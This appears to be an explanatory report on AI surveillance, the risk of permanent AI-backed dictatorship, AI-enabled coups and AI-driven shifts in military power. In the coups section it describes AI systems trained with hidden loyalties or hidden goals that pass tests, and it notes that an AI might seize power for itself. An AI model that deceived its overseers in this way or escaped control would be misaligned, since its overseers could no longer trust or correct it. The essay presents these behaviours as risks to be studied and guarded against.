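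With all the control variables included, the estimated reduction is 28%, but the standard error implies a range of about 2% to 54%. Because the police chose where to buy, some unmeasured difference between prefectures could also affect the estimate. The data omit unrest that no newspaper reported, although Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest.

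Police hiring fell in the year after a purchase of facial recognition, while desk staff made up a larger share of the new recruits. The technology seems to have replaced officers on patrol more than analysts, so a regime that relies on it still needs people to interpret the results. The firms that won contracts after unrest released about 49% more software within two years and became three times as likely to start exporting, so one government's demand for surveillance can help firms supply other governments.

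None of this shows that the technology keeps the Communist Party in power, and Beraja and colleagues say that China's stability does not yet depend mainly on AI. In November 2022, after their data end, crowds in many Chinese cities protested against pandemic restrictions despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Their study covers only facial recognition, so it can't measure what language models add. It is fairly good evidence that AI can reduce local unrest, but it doesn't settle the much larger question of whether AI can make a national government impossible to remove.

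### The security case

Governments watch people partly to protect them. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports the US government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. Officials and many members of Congress say that it helps to free hostages and prevent terrorist attacks, according to The Washington Times (2026). The 60% figure measures how much the agencies use the programme, not how many attacks it has stopped. The lapse hasn't tested that either, because collection continued. The security argument supports watching foreigners, but it does little to justify buying location data on everyone at home. Requiring a warrant for searches about Americans would still allow collection abroad.

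*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by Bostrom, makes the most far-reaching case for surveillance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city regardless of the consequences, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people. Threats of punishment would not stop them, and nobody could remove all the glass and metal. The remaining option would be to watch everyone closely enough to intervene in time.

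Bostrom calls the extreme version of AI surveillance the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would classify what the wearer was doing, and officers would check anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of its economic output.

He leaves open whether a black ball exists, says that better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He adds that more targeted measures would protect against some technologies. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make all synthetic DNA, so that nobody would need a machine to make it at home.

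The argument for surveillance is weakest for military dangers. Bostrom lists vast swarms of killer drones among the inventions that might give states a strong reason to strike first. Domestic surveillance does little to prevent such a strike, because the governments doing the watching are the ones that would launch it, and he thinks surveillance could even make conflict between states worse. These dangers require agreements or institutions that bind states.

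False alarms are a problem even when surveillance is aimed at dangerous individuals. Bostrom supposes that, after losing a few cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The imaginary software that flagged Anna's fellow citizens would flag about 1,100 innocent people for every plotter. Better data would improve the ratio, but collecting it would mean watching everyone more closely.

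A worldwide surveillance system would reduce existential risk only if it were more likely to prevent a catastrophe that milder measures would not than to enable a permanent tyranny. Nobody can estimate either probability well. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* puts the chance of a totalitarian regime that lasts indefinitely at much less than 1%, but that estimate is not for a world that already has that kind of surveillance. Until somebody identifies a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, Bostrom's argument is a good reason to study targeted controls but not to put everyone under surveillance.

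### When a rights violation becomes a risk factor

AI surveillance is best classed as both a rights problem and a risk factor for lasting tyranny, though not every programme is both. Even a small, short-lived programme can violate rights. A programme becomes a risk factor for tyranny when it makes the government harder to remove, and people can look for evidence of that effect.

| Question about a programme | Evidence of a rights problem only | Evidence of a risk factor |
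|---|---|---|
| Whom do officials search for? | Suspects in particular crimes | Opponents, judges, journalists, election officials |
| When does it grow? | After crimes or attacks | After protests or before elections |
| Who can check the searches? | A court that sees a full log | Nobody outside the agency |
| Can anyone stop it? | Agencies have obeyed orders to stop | It continues in spite of them |

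The search in *Chatrie* belongs in the middle column because the police were investigating one robbery and a court reviewed the search. Police facial recognition in China fits the right-hand column better, because purchases rose after unrest and then made unrest less likely.

Section 702 is harder to classify. It doesn't depend on AI, but Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* quotes a letter in which more than two dozen advocacy groups argue that AI makes it cheaper to search Americans' data for their habits and beliefs. Outsiders still have some control over the programme. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that in June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up a renewal the House had passed, and the law lapsed a week later.

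Other signs are worrying. According to a speech on the Senate floor, the FBI ran more than three times as many "sensitive queries" (searches about politicians, journalists, religious leaders and similar targets) in 2025 as in 2024. The FBI's director says that over 99% of its searches follow the rules. But Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* cites press reports that the surveillance court criticised agencies for using filters to find Americans' messages without logging these as searches. If the FBI's figure leaves out unlogged searches, it is weak evidence that the rules are being followed.

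The most useful evidence would be the names searched for in the sensitive queries and the reasons for those searches. The FBI might, for example, search for a senator because foreign hackers had attacked the senator's office. If most searches were like that and covered both parties, the increase would mainly be a privacy matter. If most were about the president's critics and had no link to a foreign threat, the programme would belong in the right-hand column, even if a lawyer had approved every search.

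## Would a dictatorship sustained by AI be an existential catastrophe?

A dictatorship could ruin humanity's future without killing most people if it covered the world and never ended. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes three steps to what it calls stable totalitarianism: a totalitarian regime arises, dominates all or a large part of the world, and entrenches itself permanently.

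Many dictators leave people alone if they stay out of politics, but a totalitarian government tries to make the whole population serve the state. In *The totalitarian threat*, a 2008 chapter, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He argued that they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power, and used the rest to try to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants. It isn't always clear which regimes qualify as totalitarian. In *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Democracy Paradox, the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China is now closer to totalitarianism than to authoritarianism, and the host asks listeners whether Pei goes too far.

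The first step needs little argument, since totalitarian regimes have arisen before and about half the world's countries are autocracies. No regime has come close to completing the other two steps.

### What ended earlier regimes

Hitler's regime lasted 12 years, the Khmer Rouge's four, and the Soviet Communist Party's 74. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. 80,000 Hours lists three forces that have brought such regimes down: war, resistance at home, and failed succession, in which a dictator's heirs can't or won't rule as harshly.

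War ended the most aggressive regimes, including Nazi Germany, Imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. AI could remove this check by giving one state a military lead that no alliance could overcome. The regime could then watch for anyone building up power and destroy them early.

Resistance works partly because rulers need the people who resist. Facial recognition already seems to reduce local unrest in China, and autonomous weapons would weaken resistance further, because protesters can sometimes win over conscripts but can't win over drones. If machines also did most of the work, a general strike would do the rulers little harm, as 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out. New technology might also help the resistance by making it easier to share information, but this would be little use against an army with no soldiers to persuade.

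Caplan thinks succession matters most. On the economics website Econlib (2005), he asked whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. If by nature, totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk, but if by accident, later dictators could learn from their predecessors' mistakes. He argued that a regime lasts if it finds successors as committed as its founders, but that future leaders who see freer countries tend to lose that commitment. A regime that shuts out those influences falls behind its rivals. A world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals.

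Caplan's example at Econlib (2010) was Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. Caplan claimed that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people and kept power. Nobody can test that, but a comparison in The New York Review of Books (1991) gives it some support. In its account, eight hardliners tried to save communism by force in Beijing in 1989, and eight more tried in Moscow in 1991. In Beijing the chief reformer, Deng Xiaoping, sided with the hardliners, and his authority was just enough to overcome divisions in the army. Gorbachev did not join the Moscow plotters, and Soviet communism might have survived if he had.

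The successions after Stalin and Mao also produced more reform-minded leaders, according to Torigian's *A Hard Act to Follow* (2023). But a handful of cases can't show that successors always soften a regime, and North Korea has passed power from father to son twice.

In principle, an AI could take the successor's place. A dictator could put it in charge of the army, the police and the surveillance system, with orders to carry on after his death. Error-correcting software, many copies and regular moves to new hardware could keep its goals constant. But the AI would also have to apply the dictator's wishes, for centuries, to inventions and crises he never imagined, which is harder than copying its code faithfully.

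### How likely is it?

Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years, and then last for at least a thousand, at 5%. He admitted that this involved guesswork, and he gave other figures for particular futures:

| Caplan's assumption | His probability |
|---|---|
| None (overall estimate) | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with reproductive freedom | 3% |
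| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two figures differ by a factor of 250, so nearly all of his 5% comes from futures with fewer countries. Let w be the chance that only one country remains, and suppose that every other future carries just the 0.1% risk. Then:

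0.25w + 0.001(1 − w) = 0.05, so w ≈ 0.2

Caplan's figures therefore imply a chance of up to about one in five that the world's countries merge into one. Anyone who finds that too high should also lower the 5%. Caplan wrote at Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger, and that readers who feared for their own future because of his chapter were taking him too seriously.

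80,000 Hours considers roughly the next century and multiplies three guesses. It gives a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that somebody then tries it, and a 5% chance that they succeed:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

The last figure is low because anyone trying to rule forever would have to solve hard technical problems, defeat fierce opposition and prepare for unforeseeable changes. The organisation is very unsure of all three numbers.

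Caplan's 5% over ten centuries is about 0.5% per century, which is close to 80,000 Hours' 0.3%, but the two estimates measure different things. Caplan's is for a regime that covers the whole world but could end after a thousand years, while 80,000 Hours also counts a permanent dictatorship in a single large country.

A thousand years is also far short of forever. Suppose a world dictatorship has a 1% chance of falling in any given century. Its chances of survival are:

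1,000 years: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

10,000 years: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

100,000 years: 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%

A regime can last indefinitely only if its chance of falling keeps shrinking towards zero. If humanity fully recovered after a thousand years, the dictatorship would be among the worst things ever to happen, but it would not be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition. Caplan's 5% estimate includes such cases, so his estimate for a permanent regime should be lower.

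A longer chain of reasoning shows which disagreements matter most. Write R for the rise of a totalitarian regime in a leading AI power, D for its becoming impossible to challenge from outside, and L for its lasting indefinitely:

P(R and D and L) = P(R) × P(D given R) × P(L given R and D)

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Assumption | P(R) | P(D given R) | P(L given R and D) | Result |
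|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 4% | 10% | 0.2% |
| AI solves the succession problem | 50% | 4% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Rival states keep up | 50% | 0.2% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Both | 50% | 0.2% | 80% | 0.08% |

Two people who agree that totalitarian regimes will arise can therefore give probabilities for the outcome that differ by a factor of 160. The last probability is also easy to get wrong, because it applies to a regime that already has no rivals, whereas every past regime fell or changed while rivals existed. If 1% of totalitarian regimes with rivals would last indefinitely, but 30% of those without rivals would, using the 1% figure would give an answer 30 times too low.

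80,000 Hours only sometimes recommends working on stable totalitarianism, but it ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems. Extreme power concentration is a much broader category, covering any future in which AI lets a handful of people, cruel or not, make all the important decisions, whether they gained that power by force, through enormous wealth or by controlling what others believe.

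### Coups without soldiers

A dictatorship could also begin inside a democracy. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country. They focus on AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and they considered such AI far beyond the systems of April 2025.

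Their argument depends on people being able to refuse orders. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will fire, officials who will carry out orders and workers who will keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left office rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The next in line carried out the order, but the two departures caused a public outcry. AI that replaced such people would have no career to give up, and no reason to warn anyone unless its developers had built it to.

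A coup doesn't need many active supporters. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. Such coups succeed when the rest of the army doesn't intervene. AI could therefore help a plotter both by supplying the small force that carries out the coup and by disabling or misleading the troops who might stop it.

The simplest mechanism is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. Its officers have the robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. When the president later gives an illegal order, some of the robots obey, although nobody who bought them was planning a coup. A president might also ask an AI adviser to find a legal loophole that the robots would accept but no human officer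 would take seriously. In civil government, replacing officials with AI would remove people who leak, delay and object. This would be especially dangerous in an electoral commission, whose job is to check those in power.

AI could also have a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company might have its systems trained to serve him secretly while appearing to serve the customer. If AI then did the company's research, each generation of systems could pass the loyalty to the next, and an army could eventually buy robots that had the loyalty but passed every test. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until they meet a trigger, though Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover. They also cite an experiment in which teams that could search a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model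 did not. An army that buys a finished product may also be able only to question it.

Exclusive access to advanced AI would give plotters further options. A few executives or officials might have systems far ahead of everyone else's. They could use these to find a flaw that many military machines share and take the machines over, or to design and build weapons in secret, with no human staff to report them. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If progress is slower, or several developers stay level, plotters will have a much smaller advantage.

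Earlier dictators had to keep their generals and police chiefs content. A ruler with an AI workforce could dismiss even the people who had helped him, so Davidson and colleagues think such a regime could be unusually stable. A coup in one country still doesn't by itself make the regime permanent, because other states could intervene. They might fail if the country led the world in AI, or never try if they had signed a lasting treaty not to interfere.

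A comment on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who relies on AI to seize a country can't easily use people to control that AI afterwards, so the AI might take power for itself. That risk could deter some plotters.

### Keeping people who can refuse

The safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose would restore some of these checks:

- AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help with coups or plant hidden loyalties in other systems.
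- No single person should command enough military AI to take power.
- Armed forces should use AI from several independent developers, so that one hidden loyalty can't reach every weapon.
- Independent auditors should be able to examine a model's training data and inner workings.
- AI companies should secure and log access to their most capable models, even for senior executives, and share those capabilities with auditors and legislators.

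80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* adds that extreme actions by military AI should need several independent authorisations. Suppose that three officials must each approve any use of robot soldiers at home, and that each has a one in ten chance of approving an unlawful order. If they decide independently, all three approve it once in a thousand times:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If the president chose all three for their loyalty, they might approve it nine times in ten. So how these officials get and keep their jobs matters more than how many there are.

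A powerful leader could abolish many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms on its own, and that some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. The first point is less persuasive, because a government determined to change a contract can put heavy pressure on a company. Some safeguards also move the danger elsewhere. Closer government oversight of AI companies, for example, makes it harder for an executive to seize power but may make it easier for a president.

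### One country or the whole world

A regime's cruelty is a poor guide to whether it is an existential catastrophe. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people, but they lost power in a war. A mild world government that nobody could ever replace would rule out far more of humanity's possible futures, even though it would kill far fewer people.

A national dictatorship, however cruel, may be reversible as long as other countries exist. Other states can defeat it or take in its exiles, and their example can change the minds of its future leaders. But a recovery may not last. Democracy Paradox describes a brief period in the 1980s when political reform, and even democratisation, seemed possible in China. Decades later, Pei calls the country's system close to totalitarian.

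Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* points out that people could not escape a world government's bad policies by moving abroad. If that government were also a dictatorship that no one could remove, it would meet Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe. *Singleton*, an essay on world government, also counts a stable global tyranny as an existential risk, although it argues that a single government would reduce most other existential risks, including nuclear war.

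The hardest case is a dictatorship that permanently controls one large country while the rest of the world stays free. 80,000 Hours treats this as one form of stable totalitarianism, and perhaps the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. If a fifth of humanity lived there, the loss would be immense and permanent, but most people's future would remain open. On Ord's definition, the regime would be an existential catastrophe only if it could also drastically limit what everyone else did, for instance by taking control of most of the resources in space. Otherwise it would be a risk factor, since a secure dictatorship with advanced AI might later try to expand.

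### Objections to the label

Nobody could know at the start of a world dictatorship that it would be permanent, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord's expected-value definition needs only an estimate of the chance of escape. That estimate can rest on what might bring the regime down. Foreign rivals, human soldiers or the lack of a reliable successor can bring down a dictator, but not one who has no rivals left and has replaced the soldiers and the successor with AI. Anyone who calls a regime existential should say what chance of escape they are assuming.

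People also disagree about what makes a society a dystopia. 80,000 Hours thinks a permanent ruler could make everyone rich and torture nobody, partly because a ruler who can't lose power has less reason to repress people. Someone who cares mainly about prosperity might welcome such a future, while someone who values self-government would not. *Democratising Risk* urges scholars of existential risk to state their moral assumptions openly and to make judgements about risk more democratic.

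One reply is that permanent rule is dangerous on almost any set of values, because it also makes the ruler's mistakes permanent. If the Romans had fixed their moral views permanently, slavery would still be accepted. This is a good argument against a regime that freezes its founder's opinions, but a weaker one against a gentle regime that allows debate and sometimes changes its policies. Calling the gentle regime an existential catastrophe requires a further judgement about the value of political freedom, which not everyone will share.

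The label can also serve as an excuse for an arms race. If a rival autocracy's victory would be as bad as extinction, a democratic government can justify almost any shortcut to stay ahead, including robot soldiers that it has barely tested. But Davidson and colleagues warn that competition of this kind leads to rushed deployment, which makes a coup at home more likely. A fair comparison has to include what the race adds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that racing has these effects:

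| Outcome | Without a race | With a race |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent dictatorship under the rival | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Permanent dictatorship after a coup at home | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Existential catastrophe through loss of control | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Total | 1.5% | 1.6% |

With these numbers, racing halves the danger from the rival but slightly increases the total danger. Other numbers would favour racing, so a government that wants to race has to defend its estimates for all three rows.

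Caplan warned at Econlib of a different misuse of such fears. Exaggerated worries about doomsday, he wrote, could be used to justify a world government and so prepare the way for totalitarianism. He advised anyone who wants countries to unite against threats to humanity to consider whether unification might be the greater threat.

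## How should a shift in the balance of power be classified?

A shift in the balance of power weakens one state and strengthens another, so it is not a harm in itself, whereas a nuclear winter would leave almost everyone worse off. If AI made China's armed forces stronger than America's, most Americans would see a disaster, many Chinese would see a success, and people in Brazil might hardly notice. Anyone who calls such a shift a catastrophe has to identify a harm it leads to, such as a war or domination that nobody can end.

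The classification depends largely on how fast and how large the shift is. A state may lose relative power over decades. It may instead realise that it will be much weaker in a year or two, and attack while it still can. Or a rival may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other states.

### Slow changes in rank

Countries have often risen and fallen without a catastrophe. The United States overtook Britain as the leading economic power in the late nineteenth century, and the two never fought over it. OpenAI notes in a paper on international security that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic growth have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons.

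AI may work in the same slow way, the political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until somebody builds the factories and an army works out thousands of details about how to use it. Fearon suspects that the most important military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), but uses the term unusually broadly, for everything from today's language models to machines much cleverer than people.

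A country that falls behind can still suffer. It may have to accept worse terms in a trade dispute or drop a claim to some islands, and a small neighbour of the rising power may lose much more. But governments can respond in familiar ways, such as spending more on defence, finding allies, copying the new technology or making a deal.

### Why a fast shift can cause war

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is that a rising state cannot credibly promise to hold back once it is stronger, which is a commitment problem.

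His model has a rising state, A, and a declining state, B. Each year A proposes how to divide whatever they dispute, and B either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. Let p₁ be A's chance of winning a war this year, and p₂ its higher chance from next year on. Let c be the cost of war to B, measured in years of full control over the disputed goods. Finally, let δ be the weight both states give to next year compared with this one. B does best to attack at once if:

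δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 40% to 70%, next year counts 0.9 times as much as this year, and B would lose two years' worth of the goods by fighting. The left side is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.23 and the right side is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, so B attacks.

The payoffs show why. With these weights, permanent control of everything is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. For B, that gives:

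War now: 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4

War next year: 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1

Peace: at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

From next year on, A has to leave B only what B could get by fighting then, which is worth 1. So even if A gave B everything this year, peace would be worth just 1.9 to B. A permanent even split would give each side 5, which both would prefer to war, but B knows that A would demand more as soon as it could.

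B attacks to avoid the terms it would have to accept later, even though both states agree about who is stronger. It doesn't have to fear an invasion to reason this way.

If A gained the same 30 points more slowly, at two points a year, B would never have a reason to attack. The left side would be 0.9 × 0.42 − 0.4 = −0.022 in the first year and lower in later years.

Fearon's main historical example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon doubts that it caused the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

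*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies the model to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that there is a significant risk that states will fight before one of them builds it. The model makes that plausible, since a sudden leap in AI could raise p₂ much faster than recruiting soldiers could. But B would have to foresee the leap, and governments may not know which advances in AI will matter on a battlefield.

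That uncertainty can cause wars too. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so each side may believe it would probably win. Fearon's earlier paper describes a similar case before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing its plans, and the Russians would have had little reason to believe it anyway.

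A rising state can sometimes avoid war by limiting its own new strength, if others can check that it has done so. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI might help by monitoring arms agreements or making promises binding. But limits on AI itself are currently hard to check. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors distinguished the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons each gave off. Inspectors have no comparable way to measure what an AI system can do.

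### Could AI take away nuclear retaliation?

In the numerical example, B no longer gains from war once its losses from fighting equal five years' worth of the disputed goods. At that point, B would do as well by enjoying one good year and then losing everything as by going to war. Nuclear retaliation would cause far greater losses, so nuclear weapons strongly discourage preventive war, provided that the attacker cannot stop the retaliation.

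Nuclear states try to make sure of this with a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. They hide some of their weapons on submarines and on launchers that move by road. AI could threaten these forces by combining sonar, satellite and other data to find the submarines, by tracking the launchers as they move, or by guiding a missile defence good enough to shoot down the missiles that survived the attack.

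Fearon's chapter argues that none of this is likely to work against a state that has prepared well. The attacker would have to destroy every submarine, launcher, bomber and hidden store at about the same time. That would take thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. A rough calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose that the attacker has to hit n separate targets, and destroys each with a probability of 99%, independently of the others:

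| Targets | Chance of destroying all of them |
|---|---|
| 20 | 82% |
| 200 | 13% |

Raising the success rate to 99.9% would still leave an 18% chance that at least one of the 200 survived, and one submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy several cities.

Fearon draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that merging so much sensor data may be beyond any computer, however advanced, and that decoys can make the problem harder. Missile defence is similarly difficult because a defender has to track weapons that change course unpredictably, and an enemy can add more of them or use decoys. The enemy can also attack without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences, and a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its rival's cities. Fearon adds that if AI made the oceans transparent, submarines could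 move to large lakes such as Baikal or Superior.

A cyberattack on the command system looks easier, but its effects would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the victim recovered. States can also make a cyberattack harder by keeping nuclear systems disconnected from outside networks and using printed codes.

These arguments rest on general limits on computing and engineering, and outsiders can't test them against secret data on how well navies track submarines. They are strongest for large, varied arsenals. Judging by the first row of the table, a state with twenty launchers and no submarines would have more reason to worry. Fearon also accepts that AI could improve a first strike against forces that don't adapt. The victim could adapt, but that takes time, and measures such as hiding bombs abroad are dangerous in themselves.

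Two other contributors to Kreps and colleagues' volume, Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, stress that a government may strike first if it believes it is about to lose its deterrent, even if that belief is wrong. Fearon thinks a planned attack out of the blue is unlikely. He is more concerned about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to shoot, which would add to the dangers of accidental escalation.

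### Decisive strategic advantage

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine that an AI company had announced a model able to do the work of a million first-rate programmers. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, was summarising a paper he had written with Joel Predd. They list five ways in which AGI could endanger national security:

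- A "wonder weapon" could give the first state to build it a large advantage. One example is a cyberattack so complete that the victim cannot strike back with its own.
- A broader shift in the sources of national power could favour the countries that adopt AI best.
- AI could teach non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction.
- AI systems could become independent agents that people can no longer control.
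- The race itself could cause instability, because states would act on what they believed about a rival's progress.

Of these, the wonder weapon comes closest to a decisive strategic advantage. Mitre gives a reason to doubt that inventing one first would secure such an advantage, because the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. According to NSI's (2025) summary of a talk he gave under the same title, he also stressed that reducing one of the five risks can worsen another. For example, a crash programme to build the wonder weapon first would increase instability.

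Fearon goes further and argues that neither of the first two problems is likely enough to justify an all-out arms race or a pre-emptive attack. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If nuclear retaliation remains possible, a country with far better AI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. But it could defeat states without nuclear weapons, or take territory that a nuclear rival did not consider vital.

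His argument is mainly about invasion and coercion. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of foreign leaders, though he thinks such powers are fanciful. He also offers no considered view on AI systems that escape control, which Rendall and colleagues regard as the most neglected danger of a race. They warn that a superintelligence built to put one state above all others might end up ruling that state as well.

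The history of nuclear weapons also gives some reason to doubt that an advantage in AI would last. After 1945 the United States had a large nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union, and Fujimoto and Benz describe how early American policy tried to make it last. By the early 1960s much of it had gone. Spies helped the Soviet Union catch up, and some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect espionage to make any lead in AI short-lived too. Superintelligence could be different if it improved itself so fast that a lead of a few months kept growing, but nobody yet knows whether it would.

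### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to stop anyone from gaining a decisive lead, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. Under MAIM, a state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for instance by hacking the computers that train it. If every state expected this, none would gain by trying. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund lists deterrence as one of three parts of the strategy, alongside competition and nonproliferation.

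In terms of Fearon's model, MAIM is meant to remove B's reason for war by keeping p₂ from rising. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They think states would probably threaten sabotage even without MAIM, and the proposal is meant to make those threats more stable.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in several places. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, objects that the regime works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and some of them may not. They also expect it to be temporary, because chips and algorithms keep improving. A project that needs an enormous data centre today might later fit in a building that spies would not notice.

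Sabotage could also start the war it is supposed to prevent. No agreed signal marks the point when ordinary AI research becomes a bid for dominance, whereas a missile launch is easy to recognise, so a nervous government might attack too early. The victim might also mistake a power failure in its data centre for the start of a larger attack. Mueller adds that a state can hardly threaten to punish covert sabotage if it can't tell who did it. *Against racing to AGI* concedes that a race without such a regime would also make escalation more likely, so its objection is not a case for doing nothing.

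Hendrycks and Khoja may well be right that states will threaten each other's AI projects. That makes MAIM a plausible forecast, but its critics give good reasons to doubt that the threats would stay stable for long.

### Should democracies try to stay ahead?

The argument for a democratic lead is that if some country is going to dominate the others through AI, it should be one whose voters and courts can restrain it. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University Press, argues that the "Free World" has to win the AGI race and also avert the existential risks that the winner would still face. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme for AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. A lead could also improve safety, since a country that is a year ahead can spend six months on testing without falling behind.

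Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, gives a different reason for speed. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states have to guess what their rivals can do. A faster and more open race might therefore reduce the risk of miscalculation. But states in a race have strong reasons to hide what they have, so the race may become faster without becoming more open.

Rendall and colleagues reply to those who advocate seeking a lead in AI that at most one country can win the race, and the winner might not be a democracy. Racing could also provoke a war or push the competitors into building something they can't control. They see little sign so far that China is determined to race to superintelligence. If it isn't, an American push to get there first might create the rival it is meant to beat. Brundage adds that commercial competition is already making AI companies cut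 corners on safety.

Fearon also writes that if AGI really gave godlike powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough for the winning country's citizens to trust even their own government with them. The AI that defeated a foreign rival could also help a leader seize power at home.

The word "lead" covers two different aims. A democracy that keeps its armed forces and industry level with an autocracy's, or a little ahead, makes it hard for the autocracy to dominate anyone, without giving it a sudden drop in power to fear. A democracy that seeks a decisive advantage asks its rival to accept a jump in p₂ and trust its promises afterwards. The case for the modest lead is much better, but a rival may not be able to tell which aim a new data centre serves.

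### Which shifts could be existential

A gradual change in countries' relative power is a matter for ordinary statecraft, even when AI causes it. The losses can be severe for some countries, but governments have time to adapt and can later reverse much of the change.

A fast shift that tempts a declining state to attack is a risk factor, because it makes a great-power war more likely. How much more likely depends partly on things governments can influence, such as whether nuclear forces stay hard to find and whether rivals can verify each other's promises. A false belief that those forces have become vulnerable could be enough to raise the risk, so exaggerated claims about a system for tracking submarines could do harm even if the system never worked.

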